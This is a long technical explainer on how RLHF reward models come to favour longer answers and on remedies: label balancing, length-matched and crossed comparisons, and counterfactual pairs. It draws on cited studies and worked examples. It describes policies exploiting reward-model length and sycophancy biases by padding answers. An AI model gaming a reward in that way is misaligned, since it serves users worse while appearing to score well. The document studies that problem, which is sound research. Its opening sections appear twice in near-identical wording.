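# Removing a known bias such as length from preference data: balanced and counterfactual comparisons against cheaper corrections

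## How a reward model comes to prefer longer answers

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, depends on these scores. Reward models learn to score answers from comparisons between them, and many learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. Strictly, length bias is a reward for length that remains when the content of the answer stays fixed.

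Researchers have proposed removing length bias either by changing the comparisons so that length no longer predicts which answer wins, or by leaving them unchanged and correcting the reward afterwards, which usually takes fewer resources. Knowing how comparisons become scores, and where length influences that process, helps in judging what either approach can achieve.

### From comparisons to scores

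A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks one as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). The label doesn't always come from a person who compared the two. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets, and people judged the answers side by side in only one of them, WebGPT, which has 19,600 examples of long answers to open questions. In the 100,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, the number of upvotes determines which answer is chosen. The 40,000 dialogue pairs in RLCD have synthetic labels. A language model writes both answers, and the rejected one is the answer it wrote when prompted for, say, unhelpful output.

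To get from labels to scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins about 69% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

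Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, it is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. The loss has no separate term for quality, so any property of the text that helps predict the label lowers it, and the reward combines all such properties into one number. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists some of them: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and the annotator's psychology and culture.

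### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers then train to produce answers with high scores. They rarely let it chase the score freely. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give the reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

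The penalty restrains a length bias less than one might hope. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point: the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(reward/β). Shen and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give a short answer and a padded one, and the padding earns an extra 0.1 of reward. Then the best policy gives the padded answer e² times as often, or about seven times. (Actual training stops short of this optimum, but it pulls in that direction.)

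Singhal and colleagues observed this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When they compared old and new answers of similar length, grouped into bins of 20 tokens, only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. In another run, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The judges were language models rather than humans and may themselves favor longer answers, so the 56% is better evidence that length raises the win rate than that the answers improved.

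Two other methods also use preference pairs. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It samples N answers, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one, as in the experiments of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. It uses β × log(policy probability / starting-model probability) as the reward, so a length pattern in the pairs passes directly into the policy.

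### Three sources of length bias

A reward model can learn to prefer longer answers even when annotators judge only content. A thorough answer usually takes more words than a thin one, so longer answers will win more than half the time even if annotators make no mistakes. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise for this reason. But a reward model detects thoroughness imperfectly, and length carries some information about the thoroughness it misses, so giving length some credit lowers the loss. The policy can then raise its reward by adding words without making the answer more thorough.

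Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out a version of this mathematically. They take DPO with a simple policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features of an answer, which reduces DPO to logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers. They divide the features into causal ones, which carry the answer's real worth, and spurious ones, which merely go along with the labels. With a linear approximation to the loss, spurious features generally end up with non-zero weight, by two channels:

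- Mean bias: the chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average. If the feature is length, they are longer.
- Correlation leakage: differences in length go along with differences in content, and some of the weight that belongs to content lands on length. This can happen even when chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average.

Both channels are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting ten times as many pairs from the same distribution only makes the estimate of the wrong weight more precise.

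The word "generally" in that theorem allows for an exception. The two channels enter the formula for the spurious weight with opposite signs. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula on content alone, and the features capture content without error, the two terms cancel and length gets no weight. So a correlation in the pool leads to a weight on length only if the learner measures content imperfectly, as a reward model that reads free text surely does.

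People who compare answers may like length itself, perhaps because a long answer looks like more work. Shen and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which length is a confounder that affects the labels alongside the content, and they expect annotators to lean somewhat towards longer text. Moya and colleagues instead assume that people's preferences don't change when only spurious features change. How much people do want longer answers is a separate dispute, and it greatly affects what counts as a fix.

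Length is about the easiest property of a text to detect, and a reward model may rely on it far more than the labels justify. Singhal and colleagues studied three preference datasets in which the longer answer wins only 55.7% to 63.1% of the pairs, yet the trained reward models' scores follow length closely. To find out why, they tracked each pair through several rounds of training and recorded the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive margin, and overwhelmingly the shorter one in pairs with a large negative margin, where the model scored the rejected answer much higher.

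The large positive margins alone would not convince me of a length bias, because those long answers may really have been much better. The confident errors are harder to explain without one.

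## How a reward model comes to prefer longer answers

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, depends on these scores. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, and many learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. Length bias, in the strict sense, is a higher score for a longer answer with the same content.

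Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy for length bias. One changes the comparisons so that length no longer predicts which answer wins. The other keeps the comparisons and corrects the reward afterwards, which usually takes fewer resources. To judge either, it helps to know how a reward model learns to score answers from comparisons and where length bias enters that process.

### From comparisons to scores

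A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The label does not always come from a person who compared the two. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets, and human annotators labeled only one of them, WebGPT, which has 19,600 examples of long answers to open questions. In the 100,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, upvotes determine the chosen answer. In RLCD, a set of 40,000 dialogue pairs, a language model writes both answers, and the rejected answer is the one it wrote under a prompt for, say, unhelpful output.

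To get from labels to scores, the standard tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the predicted chance that A wins is about 69%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves this prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the difference.

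Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, it is 0.37 if A was the chosen answer and 1.17 if B was. The loss has no term for quality, so using any property of the text that helps predict the label will lower it. The reward model combines all such properties into a single score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and the annotator's psychology and culture among them.

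### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers then train to produce answers with high scores. They rarely let it chase the score freely. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give the reasons for this KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

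The penalty restrains a length bias less than one might hope. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as a starting point: the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(reward/β). Shen and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give a short answer and a padded one, and the padding earns an extra 0.1 of reward. Then the best policy gives the padded answer e² times as often, or about seven times. (Actual training may stop short of this optimum, but it pulls in that direction.)

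Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew longer under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On WebGPT the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then grouped answers into 20-token bins to compare answers of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. In another run, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. The judges were language models rather than humans and may have a length bias of their own, so the 56% is poor evidence that the answers got better.

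Preference pairs can be used in two other ways. Best-of-N selection samples N answers, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, with β × log(policy probability / starting-model probability) in place of the reward, so the policy learns length patterns directly from the pairs.

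### Three sources of length bias

Even if annotators judge only content, longer answers will win more than half the time, because a thorough answer usually takes more words than a thin one. This pattern involves no annotator error, so Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. But a reward model detects thoroughness imperfectly, and length carries some information about the thoroughness it misses, so the model can lower its training loss by giving longer answers somewhat higher scores. The policy can then raise its score by adding words without being more thorough.

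Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, treat the problem mathematically. They take DPO with a simple policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features of an answer, which reduces DPO to logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers. They divide the features into causal ones, which carry the answer's real worth, and spurious ones, which merely go along with the labels. Under a linear approximation, spurious features generally end up with non-zero weight, by two channels:

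- Mean bias: the chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average. If the feature is length, they are longer.
- Correlation leakage: differences in length go along with differences in content, and some of the weight that belongs to content lands on length. This can happen even when chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average.

Both channels are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting ten times as many pairs from it would only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise.

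That theorem includes the word "generally" because the two channels have opposite signs in the formula for the spurious weight and can cancel. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula on content alone, and the features capture content without error, the two terms cancel and length gets no weight. So a correlation in the pool is not enough to produce a length bias. The learner must also measure content imperfectly, as a reward model that works from free text surely does.

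Annotators can also introduce the bias directly by preferring length itself. In Shen and colleagues' causal diagram, length is a confounder that affects the labels alongside the content, and they expect annotators to lean towards longer text. Moya and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people's preferences don't change when only spurious features change. How much people do want longer answers is a separate dispute, and it matters a good deal for deciding what counts as correcting the bias.

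The reward model can also add to the bias, because length is about the easiest property of a text to detect and the model may rely on it far more than the labels justify. In the three collections that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer wins only 55.7% to 63.1% of the pairs, yet the trained reward models' scores follow length closely. To find out why, they tracked each pair through several rounds of training and recorded the margin, which is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one when the margin was large and positive, and the shorter one when it was large and negative, meaning the model was confidently wrong. The large positive margins alone would be weak evidence of a length bias, since those longer answers may really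 have been much better. The confident errors are harder to explain by quality, because the model favored longer answers that the labels had rejected.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote answers to amplify one feature at a time while trying to keep the rest unchanged. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and people judged 100 pairs for each. Averaged across the features, the correlation between the feature and the preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so people mildly disliked what the reward models liked. Annotators' taste is therefore an unlikely explanation for the reward models' preferences, at least if these judges resemble the people who labelled the training data. The result doesn't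 show whether reward models exaggerate a pattern in their training data or credit length for the content that accompanied it there, because both would produce the same scores.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to expose this length bias, because length also predicts the winner in held-out pairs from the same collection. Shen and colleagues warn that a reward model can be nearly perfect on those pairs and still give the policy misleading rewards once the policy's answers start to differ from those in the collection.

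### What a remedy tries to change

A small model keeps these sources apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the log-odds that A beats B, log(P / (1 − P)), are simply r(A) − r(B). Suppose the score is a content part plus a length part. Then

log-odds(A preferred to B) = a × (content of A − content of B) + b × (length of A − length of B).

Other papers make the same split under different names. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides the reward into a quality component and a length component, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides the margin into a core part and a spurious part. The split is a simplification because the reward for length may level off or differ from prompt to prompt, in which case a single b is roughly an average slope.

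For example, suppose a = 1, A is better than B by 0.5 units of content, and B is 200 tokens longer. With b = 0, A wins with probability σ(0.5), about 62%. With b = 0.4 per hundred tokens, A's log-odds of winning are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so A wins only 43% of the time and the worse answer is now more likely to win.

The first of those numbers also shows that counting wins is not enough to determine b, because the imbalance in the labels depends on both a and b. If longer answers were always better by 0.5 units of content, they would win 62% of the pairs even if b were zero, and 62% is inside the range that Singhal and colleagues found.

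When b describes people's choices, it measures how much annotators like length itself. It can be larger when it describes a reward model's scores, because it then also includes credit for content that was wrongly given to length and any exaggeration introduced in training. A remedy is meant to bring the reward model's b to its proper value.

Many researchers think b should be zero, but it can be positive or negative. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question came with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). By their standard, padding should not change how often the correct answer beats the incorrect one, but it made a significant difference in all five models. An older model favoured the padded answers.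 Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored them lower, so their b was negative, which indicates overcorrection.

All this assumes that someone has decided to look at length. A bias is targeted when someone has named it in advance and can measure or vary it. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each prompt and answer, which is easy to do for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers four features that a few lines of code can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the markers for bold type. Sycophancy is harder to count, but it can also be a target because a writer or a language model can add flattery to an answer without changing its claims.

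There are four views on what to do about b for a targeted bias like length. The first is to balance the human comparisons by selecting or collecting preference pairs in which the longer answer wins no more often than it loses, or in which both answers are about equally long. The second is to write counterfactual pairs, in which a rewrite changes an answer's length but is meant to leave its content unchanged, so that the reward model gets direct evidence of how much length itself should count. The third, which takes less work, is to keep the trained reward model and remove the contribution of length from its scores. Finally, some researchers dispute that b should be zero and would keep as much of the preference for length as people really have.

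## Balancing the human comparisons

Human comparisons can measure how much annotators like length itself, provided someone chooses the pairs so that length and content vary separately. A trained reward model's scores don't show this, so anyone who corrects the reward afterwards must decide on other grounds how much of the preference for length to remove.

Repairing the preference pairs also helps every method that learns from them, including DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct. DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used: from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

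Attempts to limit length later in the process did less well. During PPO, Singhal and colleagues tried tripling the KL penalty, leaving out long answers, adding a length penalty to the reward and rescaling the rewards. Some of these runs failed to train. The policies that did train still wrote longer answers than the model they started from, and they won only 41% to 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Length also accounted for about as much of the reward gain as before, so the researchers traced the problem to the reward model and its data. A side experiment supports this conclusion, because it showed that the direction of the bias depended on what the labels rewarded. A reward model trained on harmlessness labels gave longer answers lower scores (the correlation was about −0.3), perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless, and PPO with that model did not lengthen answers.

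### Discarding labels until length stops predicting the winner

Label balancing is the simplest fix because it needs no new labels. Singhal and colleagues sort the pairs into bins 10 tokens wide by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in 900 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 700, they discard 200 of the 900 at random. Once every bin has as many pairs as the bin for the opposite difference, length alone can't predict the chosen answer better than chance.

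*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* uses a softer version. If f is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, the share of such pairs in the training sample becomes

e^(f/τ) / (e^(f/τ) + e^((1−f)/τ)),

where τ is a "balance temperature". For f = 60%, a temperature of 1 gives 55% and a temperature of 2 gives 52%. The setting matters, because any temperature below about 0.5 would make this imbalance worse. The formula also ignores the size of the difference, so an answer that is longer by five tokens counts the same as one that is longer by five hundred.

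Both versions equalise wins between longer and shorter answers regardless of why the longer answer won. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Two pools each contain 1,000 pairs, all from the same length band, so the difference in length is about the same in every pair. Annotators choose the better answer whenever there is one, and any preference for length affects only pairs whose answers are equally good.

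| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better, and wins | 500 | 450 |
| Shorter answer is better, and wins | 300 | 350 |
| Equal content, longer answer wins | 100 | 150 |
| Equal content, shorter answer wins | 100 | 50 |
| Longer answer's share of all wins | 60% | 60% |
| Its share in equal-content pairs, before balancing | 50% | 75% |
| Its share in equal-content pairs, after balancing | 40% | 67% |

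The annotators in pool 1 don't care about length, while those in pool 2 clearly prefer longer answers. Balancing treats the pools identically because the longer answer wins 600 pairs in each. It randomly discards 200 of those wins in each pool and keeps 400. Among pool 1's pairs with equal content, about 67 of the longer answer's 100 wins remain, against 100 for the shorter one, so balancing has overcorrected and the data now favour shorter answers. In pool 2, 100 of the longer answer's wins in such pairs remain, against 50 for the shorter one, so balancing has undercorrected and the data still favour longer answers.

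Keeping two thirds of the longer answer's wins multiplies its odds of winning by two thirds, which subtracts about 0.41 from its log-odds in every pair of the band, regardless of content. Pool 1 needed no subtraction. Pool 2 needed a subtraction of 1.10 to remove the preference for length, because the longer answer's odds of winning among equal-content pairs were 3 to 1. The right amount depends on how annotators choose between answers of equal content, which can't be determined from the total count of wins.

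Moya and colleagues' analysis suggests that the error in pool 1 may be common. Balancing removes the average bias towards longer chosen answers. That bias would otherwise offset the leakage from content, and the leakage that remains can give length a negative weight.

### Balancing in practice

Singhal and colleagues tested label balancing in 2023 and 2024 with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by present standards. They also trained 13-billion-parameter reward models, which were only slightly more accurate. To measure how closely scores follow length, they sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score among them, and averaged the correlations over prompts.

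| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, ordinary reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy with random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with length, ordinary reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
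| Correlation with random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Some loss is expected if the correction works, because a reward model that uses length has an advantage on held-out pairs in which the longer answer tends to win. On WebGPT, though, the balanced model did worse than always picking the longer answer. Its accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs is only about two standard errors above chance, so removing length left that reward model with little ability to predict preferences.

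The correlation between score and length does not measure b directly. If the longer of the eight answers are also more thorough on average, a reward model with b = 0 will show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero will mean that b is negative. The figures for WebGPT and Stack Exchange are therefore compatible with the kind of overcorrection seen in pool 1. Part of the 0.62 correlation on RLCD may be credit for real content, but the ordinary reward model's correlation was 0.67, so balancing changed little there.

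Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange. The policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for ordinary PPO, and it beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. This win is more convincing than most in the study because the balanced policy's answers were about 40% shorter than ordinary PPO's, so any bias the judges had toward longer answers would have counted against it. On RLCD the balanced policy also wrote less than ordinary PPO (82 tokens against 94), but it won only 44% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues give no policy result for balancing on WebGPT.

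Ordinary PPO was a low bar, because the reward for length alone did about as well. That reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target of 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack Exchange and 120 on RLCD. It did nearly as well as ordinary PPO on WebGPT and slightly better on the other two collections. Its policies beat the starting model in 59% of comparisons on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO.

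But length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-trained policies. Training on the length-only reward without the KL penalty did little better, at 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty steers the policy away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers.

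They attribute the bias that remains after balancing to the few easy pairs in their record of margins, since the longer answer wins in most of them. Balancing equalises the number of wins for longer and shorter answers, but it does not make those wins equally easy to learn from. This seems likely to happen in RLCD, where a language model prompted for unhelpful output may write an answer that is both short and obviously poor, whereas a win for a shorter answer may depend on something subtler.

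Easy pairs seem to explain only part of reward models' correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on about half of the pairs, the ones in which an earlier model had low confidence. The correlation fell to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three.

Random pairing, which was not designed with length in mind, avoided the loss of accuracy. It adds pairs in which the winner is an answer that annotators rejected and the loser is a chosen answer to another prompt. The winner may be poor, but it answers the question. The extra pairs amounted to 25% of the original data. They probably lowered the correlation with length because relevance is easy to learn and has little to do with length, and because the winners come from the rejected answers, which tend to be shorter.

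Its policy results were mixed. On Stack Exchange, the policy won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, with answers of almost the same length (256 tokens). On WebGPT it roughly tied, winning 49% with answers of 139 tokens instead of 230. On RLCD it won only 44%, and its answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under ordinary PPO, even though the correlation between the reward model's score and length had fallen by a third. Lowering that correlation therefore does not guarantee shorter answers from the policy.

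More recent work combines balancing with other methods, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* trains small reward models on balanced samples, with a length penalty in the loss, and uses them to select the pairs on which a policy then trains by DPO. It reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Setting the penalty to zero lowered the win rate from 13.81% to 11.70% for a Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference collection, and from 7.55% to 6.91% for a Llama model trained on the smaller HelpSteer collection. Training on all the pairs, without selection, gave 9.33% and 5.55%. The penalty evidently still helped when the samples were balanced. The comparison doesn't show how much balancing added, because the gain that remains without the penalty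 may come from the selection rule alone. The win rates are also not adjusted for the benchmark judge's preference for longer answers.

### Pairs of equal length

A team collecting new labels can avoid discarding the wrong ones by showing annotators only pairs of answers matched for length. Neither answer is longer, so the labels reflect differences in content or in some other unmatched feature, such as formatting.

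Matching responses on length protects the estimate of a, the weight on content, but doesn't help estimate b, the weight on length. The length term, b × (length of A − length of B), is zero for every matched pair, so a reward model with b = 0 fits the data exactly as well as one with b = 0.4 or b = −0.4 per hundred tokens. The data therefore leave b undetermined rather than setting it to zero.

Something else in the training then determines b. In a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights, b would shrink to zero, because a non-zero value would increase the penalty without improving the fit. A neural reward model has no separate weight for length that such a penalty could act on. It starts from a pretrained language model and learns features of the text, some of which, such as the number of points an answer makes, will usually increase with length. Training the policy still requires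 the reward model to score short answers against long ones, a comparison that the training pairs left out.

Approximate matching helps less than one might expect, because closer matches give weaker evidence about length. Suppose b is 0.4 per hundred tokens and two answers have equal content. If they differ by 200 tokens, the longer one wins 69% of the time, and about 30 such pairs put the result two standard errors from an even split. If they differ by 10 tokens, the longer one wins 51% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 pairs to reach the same separation.

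Matching answers on length also removes the comparisons in which annotators weigh added content against added length. When both answers have 200 words, annotators never have to decide whether one more useful point is worth another 50 words. A reward model trained only on matched pairs has to extrapolate when it scores answers that differ in this way.

### Varying length independently of content

A crossed design measures b directly. For each prompt, it includes short and long versions of both good and poor answers, so that the longer answer is better no more often than it is worse. How often annotators choose the longer answer at a given difference in content then shows how much they value length itself.

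Balancing length against quality requires short, good texts and long, poor ones, but an ordinary pool of text has few of these, and a random sample of it will contain hardly any. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) started with 1,308 English essays by secondary-school students, each with an expert score of 2, 3 or 4. When they sorted the essays by length into thirds, only 22 essays in the shortest third had a score of 4, and only 15 in the longest third had a score of 2.

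They chose five essays for each of the nine combinations of expert score and length, and asked 84 trainee teachers to rate nine essays each, one from every combination. Averaged over the three quality levels, the trainees' ratings were 3.11 for short essays, 2.78 for medium ones and 2.70 for long ones. The trainees rated longer essays lower mostly when the essays were weak. Essays with an expert score of 2 averaged 2.33 when short and 1.49 when long.

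A crossed design depends on an accurate measure of content, so these results show that the trainees had a negative b only if the expert scores measured quality correctly. In a separate analysis of 2,389 essays, Fleckenstein and colleagues found that length explained a further 24% of the variance in expert scores after accounting for the students' English proficiency and background. If the experts gave too much credit for length, a long essay with a score of 3 was worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees may have noticed. The researchers think it more plausible that the experts were right to count length to some degree, but they can't confirm this from their data.

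In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied length within pairs that the same people had already judged. A language model answered 30 legal tasks under prompts for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work, and practising lawyers compared the answers. The lawyers preferred the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. In 99.3% of those comparisons, however, the higher-level answer was also longer, so it was unclear whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

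To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker answer it was paired with, at the same quality setting but with the length difference reversed. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the original weaker answer had 600, the new one had to have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the reversal, and they preferred it 43.7% of the time afterwards.

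On the log-odds scale, those win rates are 0.86 and −0.25. If the reversal changed only the sign of the length term, content contributed about 0.30 and length about 0.56. The study attributes about 66% of the original advantage to length, using win rates instead of log-odds. With only twelve lawyers, that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 94%.

Even that figure may not measure a bias. Changing the length of a legal memo without changing its content is harder than changing a number in a table. A language model that has to write 1,400 words instead of its original 600 may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to rate the new version higher. It may also add padding or errors, in which case the study understates how much they like length.

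Other studies find that people favor longer answers, but they don't separate length from content. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, reports that humans slightly prefer the longer answer, a little more than language-model judges do. The preference grows with the difference in length up to about 100 words and then weakens, possibly because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators' ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem.

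These patterns suggest that a single b is a crude summary. In Yang and colleagues' original comparisons, the excellent or good answer won 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 to 3,171 words). The lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. A crossed collection therefore needs several sizes of length difference, because two versions per answer would test only one, and how the effect changes with size is unknown.

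A well-crossed collection also won't give a reward model with b = 0 if its annotators like length, because the model will learn their b. Balancing the labels afterwards doesn't reliably remove this preference, as a third invented pool shows. Suppose the longer answer is better in 400 pairs, the shorter is better in 400, and the remaining 200 pairs have equal content and split 150 to 50 in favour of the longer answer. The longer answer then wins 550 pairs. Discarding 100 of those wins at random evens the totals, but the longer answer still wins about 71% of the remaining equal-content pairs. A better method is to estimate b from the crossed pairs and then leave the length term out of the score, which amounts to correcting the reward with a number that came from human evidence. Whether to remove the preference at all is a separate question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model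 in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but also gives reasons to doubt that people's true preferences are independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes explicitly ask for longer answers.

### Telling annotators to ignore length

If annotators could ignore length when asked, most of this balancing would be unnecessary. A direct test would give two groups the same pairs and tell only one group to ignore length. The closest evidence, from essay marking, is not encouraging.

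Fleckenstein and colleagues review a study in which trainee teachers were explicitly told to grade on content alone, but errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation still affected their grades. The review also covers research showing that raters' scores follow length closely even when the scoring guide doesn't mention it. Most studies in one survey found correlations between length and score of 0.5 to 0.7, although part of that will be because better essays are longer. One proposal is to train raters on examples that vary in length at every score level. It isn't clear that training helps, since two studies found that experienced raters' scores correlated with length slightly more strongly than novices' scores did.

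These results make it risky to assume that a line in the guidelines will bring b to zero, although they concern spelling rather than length, and essay markers who read one text at a time rather than annotators who compare two. That assumption is also risky for language-model judges. The evaluation prompt in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* tells the judge to avoid length bias, but the study doesn't compare it with a prompt that omits the instruction.

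Giving annotators something specific to look for may work better than telling them what to disregard. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compares overall quality ratings from two groups, one of which also checked each answer for a list of errors. That group's overall ratings correlated more strongly with every type of error on the list. Guidelines can evidently change what annotators pay attention to, so a team worried about padding could ask them to mark repetition or irrelevant material before they choose. Annotators may then give too much weight to whatever is on the list.

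Yang and colleagues also had lawyers score the answers against detailed rubrics, which award points for particular legal elements and deduct them for faults such as irrelevant material. Under the rubrics, the higher-level answer, which was nearly always the longer one, won 54.2% of comparisons (counting ties as half), against 66.9% when lawyers simply chose between two answers. The lawyers may have stopped rewarding length, or the rubrics may have left out real quality that lawyers noticed when comparing answers directly. Scoring the length-reversed answers with the same rubrics would help to separate these explanations.

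## Writing counterfactual pairs that vary one feature

Ordinary data contain few short, good answers or long, poor ones, and more careful selection can't produce a comparison that nobody has written. A language model can write the missing one by padding or trimming an existing answer, which gives a counterfactual pair. (How often the content really stays the same is a separate question.)

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, give a geometric argument for counterfactual pairs. If you plot answers by content and length, natural answers lie close to a curve, because conveying more takes more words. Moving along the curve changes content and length together, but a rewrite can move off the curve to a point with the same content and a different length.

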